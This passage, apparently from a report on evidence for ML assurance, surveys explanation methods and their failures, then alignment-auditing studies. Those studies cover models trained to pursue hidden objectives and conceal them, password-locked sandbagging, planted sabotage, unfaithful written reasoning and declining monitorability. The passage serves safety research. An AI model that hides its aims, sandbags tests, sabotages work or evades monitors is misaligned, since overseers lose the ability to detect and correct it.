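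As printed, one of the six rules predicts that men under 45 with at least four earlier offences will not reoffend. The outcomes are probably swapped, because the people predicted to reoffend had 9.89 earlier offences on average and the others had 2.75. None of the rules mentions race, so an auditor who read only the rules would miss that African Americans made up 70% of the people predicted to reoffend and 50% of the others.

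*CFIRE* (2025) builds rules from sets of features that often appear together in local explanations. It was tested on 50 accurate models per task to check that equally good models yield equally good rules. *CFIRE* also notes that different local explainers give different explanations of the same prediction, so the result of any method in this group depends on which explainer is used.

### What 300 clean explanations can show

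Suppose an engineer draws n cases at random, explains each one, and finds no sign of a tag. If the model uses the tag in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/n.

With n = 300 the limit is 1%. A sample that size would easily have revealed the horse classifier's use of the caption, since even ten random explanations have only an 11% chance of missing a strategy used in a fifth of cases. But a model that receives 100,000 photographs could still use some unseen strategy on nearly 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 explanations.

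The calculation assumes that the explanation reveals the strategy whenever the model uses it, and that the reader recognises it. If that happens only half the time, 300 clean explanations support a limit of 2%. The cases must also be chosen at random, so the limit doesn't apply to a set picked by SP-LIME.

More seriously, the limit holds only for the distribution sampled. If all 300 photographs came from a source that never adds tags, every explanation of the horse classifier would be clean, but the classifier would still rely on the tag in the first tagged photograph it was given. This problem is most extreme when someone has planted a backdoor in the model.

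### Heatmaps of a randomised network

All of this depends on the explanations reflecting the model, and some do not. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. This erases what the network learned, so its heatmaps should change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly did.

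In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had used the digit's shape to reach its answer.

This happens because these maps mostly trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because people expect the bird to matter.

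Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image, fell between passing and failing. The bird remained visible in its map after much of the network had been randomised, so a viewer could easily miss that the map had changed almost at once in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

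LRP, the method behind the horse finding, also performs poorly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that its maps still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised. A modified version of LRP removed much of the outline. This flaw would be a serious problem for anyone who had only the heatmaps, but it doesn't undermine the horse result, which rests on the edited photographs.

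*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the randomisation test mixes up the effect of the model with other factors, and describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including one based on SHAP, do respond to randomised parameters, so the failure is not general. But passing the test is only a necessary condition, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says. It shows that a map depends on the model but does not show that the map is right.

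### A biased model with harmless explanations

LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They query the model on altered inputs that often look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a two-part model. One part labels defendants as high risk purely because they are African American, and the other uses a harmless feature unrelated to race. A detector trained to tell real records from altered ones sends real records to the biased part and everything else to the harmless part. The model therefore discriminates against real defendants, but queries from LIME and SHAP mostly reach the harmless part, so the explanations mostly reflect the harmless feature instead of race.

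This attack requires a dishonest developer, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A simple count of labels by race would also expose this particular model, because its labels match race exactly on real records. The attack defeats an auditor who relies on explanations instead of looking at outputs. Still, a product's vendor may supply the explanations, which is a good reason not to accept them as the only evidence of fairness.

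### When a zero attribution means nothing

Even when the model was not built to mislead and the calculation is exact, a Shapley value may not show what would happen if a feature changed, which is what people usually want to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, attributions can be no better than random guessing at predicting this.

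A model with one feature shows why, because the feature's Shapley value is the output minus the average output. Suppose f(x) = x² − x, and x is 0.8 in half of the background data and −0.8 in the rest. The average output is 0.64. At x = 1 the output is 0, so the attribution is −0.64, which suggests that a high x lowers the score. Yet raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. The attribution compares the output at x = 1 with outputs at distant points, so it doesn't measure how the output changes near x = 1.

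The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and treats each feature separately when the features don't interact. It assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend in a few places, as neural networks are. It shows that if a rule uses the attribution to infer how the model behaves near x, its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, so it does no better than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, since the rule has to work for every model in the class, and trained networks may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method worked well on images. The image test is perhaps a little harsh, since it treats single pixels as features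 and few people want to know about a single pixel.

Another reply is that an attribution divides up a score the model has already given, and isn't meant to predict the effect of changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues say much the same about LRP. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an assurance case, where the claim is usually that the model would give the same answer without the tag.

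For that claim, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, repeatedly if necessary. Suppose a 1% change in output matters, the feature may vary by 5%, and the output never changes faster than the input. If the model is sensitive to one pixel, each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five queries find it at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels together, a 90% chance requires about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A source tag covers far more than ten pixels, so random search is impractical. If a heatmap points to the tag, one edit is enough to test it. Local explanations therefore seem most useful for suggesting what to test, with the test itself as the evidence.

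*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. The core proof takes four lines and has been checked in Lean. In the temperature model with two matching sensors, one training run relied more on the first sensor and another more on the second, so a faithful ranking puts a different sensor first each time. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two sensors unordered. So if a vendor has retrained a model since last year, last year's explanation may not describe the new version, even if both versions score the same.

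Some researchers conclude that it is better to use models interpretable by design, or to study a network's internal workings directly.

### Whether an explanation helps anyone

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (who also worked on the papers by Adebayo and by Bilodeau) distinguished three ways to evaluate an explanation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts use the explanations in their real work, and researchers measure whether they do it better.
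- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simpler task that resembles the real one.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a computed score stands in for usefulness.

Most of the evidence above is of the last kind, including GLocalX's fidelity and the randomisation tests. This evidence is easy to gather and useful for ruling out methods, but a rule set can have high fidelity and still mislead its readers.

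Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people choose between classifiers. They trained one to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. It was right on 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on clues such as the word "Posting" in the headers. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test score alone would have picked the wrong one. People recruited online saw explanations from both and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. When the examples were picked at random, 75% chose correctly, and the share was higher when SP-LIME picked them.

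In another test, 27 graduate students looked at ten predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change was large, but the test had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations. The fault was also very easy to recognise, because it takes no special knowledge to see that snow isn't part of a wolf.

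A safety engineer has a harder job, because the model may have a fault nobody has thought of, or no fault at all. An application-grounded test would give engineers several sign classifiers, some with hidden faults, and show explanations to only half of the engineers. It would count the faults each group found and the sound models each group rejected, because a plausible heatmap can hide a real fault or suggest one that doesn't exist.

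## From a pneumonia model to a language model: explaining a whole model

Explanations of single outputs don't tell engineers how a model handles inputs nobody has examined. For that, they would need to understand the whole model, but Ashmore and colleagues list the lack of global methods for interpreting complex models as an open challenge (ML09). A few medical models come close to being readable, because doctors can inspect every part and correct the parts that are wrong. Nobody can do this with a large language model, so researchers have instead tested their interpretability tools by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it.

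### A model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains why the researchers still decided not to try them on patients. Another method in the project had produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

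The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

Test scores would not have exposed this mistake, because the test patients came from the same data set and had received the same care. A model that treated asthma as protective would, if anything, score slightly better than one that did not.

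The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks' error about asthma, such as removing that variable or retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same error about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

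### How an additive model makes the mistake visible

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and trained a generalized additive model. It calculates

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that depends on a single variable, such as age. In logistic regression all the curves are straight lines, but in this model training can give them any shape. A more accurate version adds terms for pairs of variables, which people can view as heat maps. Of the 1,035 possible pairs, the researchers kept ten, so the complete model can be shown in 56 plots.

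The model converts a total s into a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers the risk to 7.8%, while being 86 adds 0.35 and raises it to 13.6%.

The asthma term was below zero, so the model had learned the same pattern as its predecessors. A doctor who sees this can set the term to zero or redraw it above zero. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.5 and a patient's total is −2, a risk of 12%. Setting the term to zero leaves the other terms unchanged and raises the total to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. The researchers also centre every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

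This repair may leave part of the false benefit in the wheezing term, because wheezing is another of the 46 variables and patients with asthma are more likely to wheeze. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining could make that worse, because the wheezing term might then absorb the rest. A value of zero is also too low for a patient the hospital might send home. The data include few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment, so doctors have to supply a better value from their own knowledge.

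The pictures also revealed problems that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had an odd flat stretch, and when the researchers checked, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The value was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered their heart rates normal and not entered them.

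Making the model readable reduced its accuracy little or not at all. The table gives the area under the curve for pneumonia deaths and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
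| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data set, which makes them about as accurate as the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the same work, also describes the neural networks and the additive model as equally accurate.

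The readmission model is less encouraging for ML09. It has 3,956 variables and 4,456 terms. A doctor could in principle read every term, but at one minute each that would take 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead picked three patients and showed the six terms that raised each one's risk the most, which is a local explanation. This explanation is exact because the model's terms add up to its score, whereas LIME approximates the model with a second formula.

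### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read, and that explaining an opaque model is a poor substitute. A separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use it instead of the model. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

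An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use variables correlated with race rather than race itself, in a way the formula could not reproduce. The formula would then be a bad account of how COMPAS works, though COMPAS's effects on defendants could still be unfair.

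Rudin also argues that a model doesn't have to be opaque to be accurate. A list of three rules predicts arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers. If clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly and the errors are independent, at least 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73% of the forms will contain an error.

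The claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, where each variable already means something to the people who use it. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Understanding the models helped much more than changing the algorithm, because it revealed mistakes in the data, much as the heart-rate curve did. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* takes the same view of healthcare and points to similar resistance to opaque models in finance.

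Others think this asks too much. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that readable algorithms cannot model many real problems adequately. It cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if nobody understands it. The pneumonia networks show a problem with that argument, because they looked best on past records but might have harmed patients if used for admissions. *No silver bullet* objects instead that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even the models people call interpretable need explaining. The readmission model, which has 4,456 terms, supports this objection.

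For images and language, nobody knows of a simple model that is as accurate as a large neural network. An additive model of a photograph would give each pixel its own curve, but a horse can stand anywhere in the picture, so the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a horse is there. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, an additive model would need 100 million terms just to score each token in each position, and it would still miss how words change one another's meaning. Rudin thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Rudin's supporting examples come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. An assurer assessing a general-purpose language model has no three-rule alternative to recommend, and must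 study the opaque model itself.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. One activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading them one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is meant to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few meaningful parts, called features. SMIRK's autoencoder compressed its input, but a sparse autoencoder typically has many more features than there are activations and keeps nearly all of the features at zero.

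1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer.
2. Train an encoder that turns x into feature values, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), none of which can be negative.
3. Train a decoder that rebuilds the activations from the features, x′ = W₂f + b₂. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's value.
4. Adjust both to minimise |x − x′|² + λ × (the sum of the feature values). The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features.
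5. Collect the texts on which each feature is most active, and have a person or another language model label what they share.
6. Strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs, to see whether its output changes as the label suggests.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values 3 and 4. Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them exactly with values of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with a value of 5, so its penalty is lower. If the model uses that direction for one concept, such as legal language, the autoencoder has found a feature that can't be seen in either activation alone.

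The same arithmetic can mislead by merging concepts that the model handles separately. If the first direction stands for law and the second for horses, a training text full of disputes about horses would favour a single "horse law" feature. The features also reconstruct the activations imperfectly, and the explanation omits whatever they fail to reconstruct. An assurer therefore cannot treat a list of labelled features as a complete inventory of the model.

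### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. An attribution graph adds the connections between features, one prompt at a time.

Researchers first train transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder uses sparse features to approximate the calculation that part of a layer performs, rather than to rebuild the layer's activations. The researchers then run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active. They hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and add a correction for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

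With these held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. If the prompt asks for the opposite of "hot", an "opposite" feature with a value of 2 and a connection weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to a later "cold" feature. A "temperature" feature with a value of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2. The graph shows these contributions as arrows of strength 3 and 2. The researchers trace the arrows back from the answer to the words of the prompt, delete the weak ones, and group features with similar labels. Finally, they suppress a group in the original model and check that the answer changes.

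The graph is a local explanation, even though it can contain hundreds of steps. On a prompt without the "opposite" feature, that value is 0 and the arrow disappears. A new prompt also changes the attention pattern, which changes the strength of the connections. Reading more graphs has the same limit as reading more heatmaps, because a harmful mechanism may operate on prompts outside the sample.

### Looking for a hidden objective

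In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could find an objective deliberately trained into a language model. The objective concerned reward models, which developers use during training to score answers in place of human judges. Reward models have flaws that a language model can learn to exploit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeat the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. Next they trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the five they had held back, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

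*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in Anthropic's original auditing game found the hidden objective. The auditing methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and unusual prompts. In one kind of prompt, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's answer, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. In another, the model continues a third-person description of an assistant that behaves oddly, which worked in 11.4% of samples.

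In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents did so in 42%. Part of that gain comes from trying more often, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so the success rates may be lower on a new model. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact words. Both need access that an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has.

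The replication's objective was harder to uncover with prompts, since both unusual kinds almost never worked after the final stage of training. A sparse autoencoder did give a clue, because one of its features was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or by telling people to vote. But the researchers already knew the objective, and they looked for the feature on prompts from the model's own training data. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, as well as to machine learning. An auditor who didn't know the objective could easily have labelled it "chemistry" and looked no further. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a real audit.

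### When a simpler probe does better

A linear probe also uses activations but needs much less computation. It calculates a weighted sum, w·x + b, with weights fitted to labelled examples, such as prompts with and without harmful intent. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The probes did better, which is partly why the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives achieved similar results on tasks where sparse autoencoders had seemed promising, including detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

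Researchers disagree about whether the DeepMind results are evidence that the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. In a discussion of the results, Marks objected that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not produce a better detector, so the experiment did not test whether the list was good. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a large gap still suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, and that several other practical uses had also failed. Another participant noted that the features contain less information than the activations they come from, which puts any detector built on them at a disadvantage.

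Marks's objection is fair, but it supports only a modest claim for the method. In the same exchange, Marks and a DeepMind researcher largely agreed that sparse autoencoders are best seen as a way to group activations and suggest hypotheses, not to find the model's true units of thought. Marks also acknowledged that semantic search had proved a good alternative in the auditing game. For an assurer, the main difference is that a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect the fault, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might point to a fault nobody has thought of, though experiments are needed to establish how often it does.

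### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench*, the broadest test so far, planted 14 behaviours in a language model, among them flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. It planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

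| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

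The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped in particular cases but brought little benefit on any type of model. For one model sceptical of regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but continuing plain text with a helper raised them to 15 in 16. In another case, the model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming competitions. This was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) accept that a stronger investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

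The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a real hidden fault would resemble. The benchmark is also easier than a real audit in one way, because every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator never has to decide whether a model is clean.

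*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave clean models distracting habits, such as double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, flagging all three clean models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Five models are too few to show that the auditors did worse than chance, but the result is too weak to support a safety case.

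Probes detected one of the sandbaggers, but the double negatives also triggered them. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders during the game, and the researchers found only afterwards that these showed some promise. The most useful result was that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. A developer could do this to every model before testing it, without first finding out which ones sandbag. The training may work less well on a model that isn't locked with a password.

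*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a third game, in which Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports identified only one of the three saboteurs, so an assurer who read only those reports would have approved the other two. The agent's summaries of single transcripts were nearly always right, but averaging hid the clear cases of sabotage because all five models occasionally behaved erratically. The human found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

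### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the easiest explanation to obtain. It is also part of the calculation, because the model reads each word it has written before producing the next. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text has to contain some of the work that led to the answer. This gives written reasoning an advantage over a heatmap, which is calculated afterwards. But written reasoning explains only one answer at a time, and nothing forces the model to include everything that affected that answer.

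The gap can be large. In a 2025 test, Anthropic researchers added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. In 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed under other measures.

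Newer models also need their notes less. The UK AI Security Institute measures this with mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The ability to reason without writing may come with better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, developers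 cannot easily avoid it while building more capable models.

More text does not always help the reader either. In one of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, as Exame reports. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. A plausible justification may have led the monitor to classify the action as harmless, as it might mislead a person. In other experiments, the reasoning sometimes exposed problems that the actions alone did not, so a developer has to measure the effect for each pair of model and monitor.

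### What an assurer could claim today

For an additive model with a few dozen terms, an assurer can claim that doctors have examined the whole model, term by term, and have corrected or justified each term that conflicts with medical knowledge. The claim holds for every patient the model may be used on, because the model contains no other terms. The evidence should include the doctors' reasons, since the asthma curve looks like a discovery to anyone who does not know that asthma patients were usually sent to intensive care. It should also report accuracy before and after the corrections, and explain why a small drop on past records may be acceptable.

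Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs support much narrower claims. An assurer can say that, on certain prompts, a certain feature was active and suppressing it changed the answer in a stated way. This is good evidence about a suspected mechanism, but it does not show that the model contains no others. An assurer can also report how often a probe detects a known fault on labelled data, though that rate may not hold if the data distribution shifts.

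A model's written reasoning is more useful when it reveals a problem than when it appears harmless. A developer could report the share of planted violations caught by a monitor with access to the reasoning, and should repeat the measurement for each new model because the underlying abilities are changing quickly.

A clean audit is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm, and the assurer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. If the audit would find such a behaviour 58% of the time, the rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers that chance to 4.5% (0.042/0.942). For the most difficult type of model, where audits succeed 22.2% of the time, the chance falls only to 8%.
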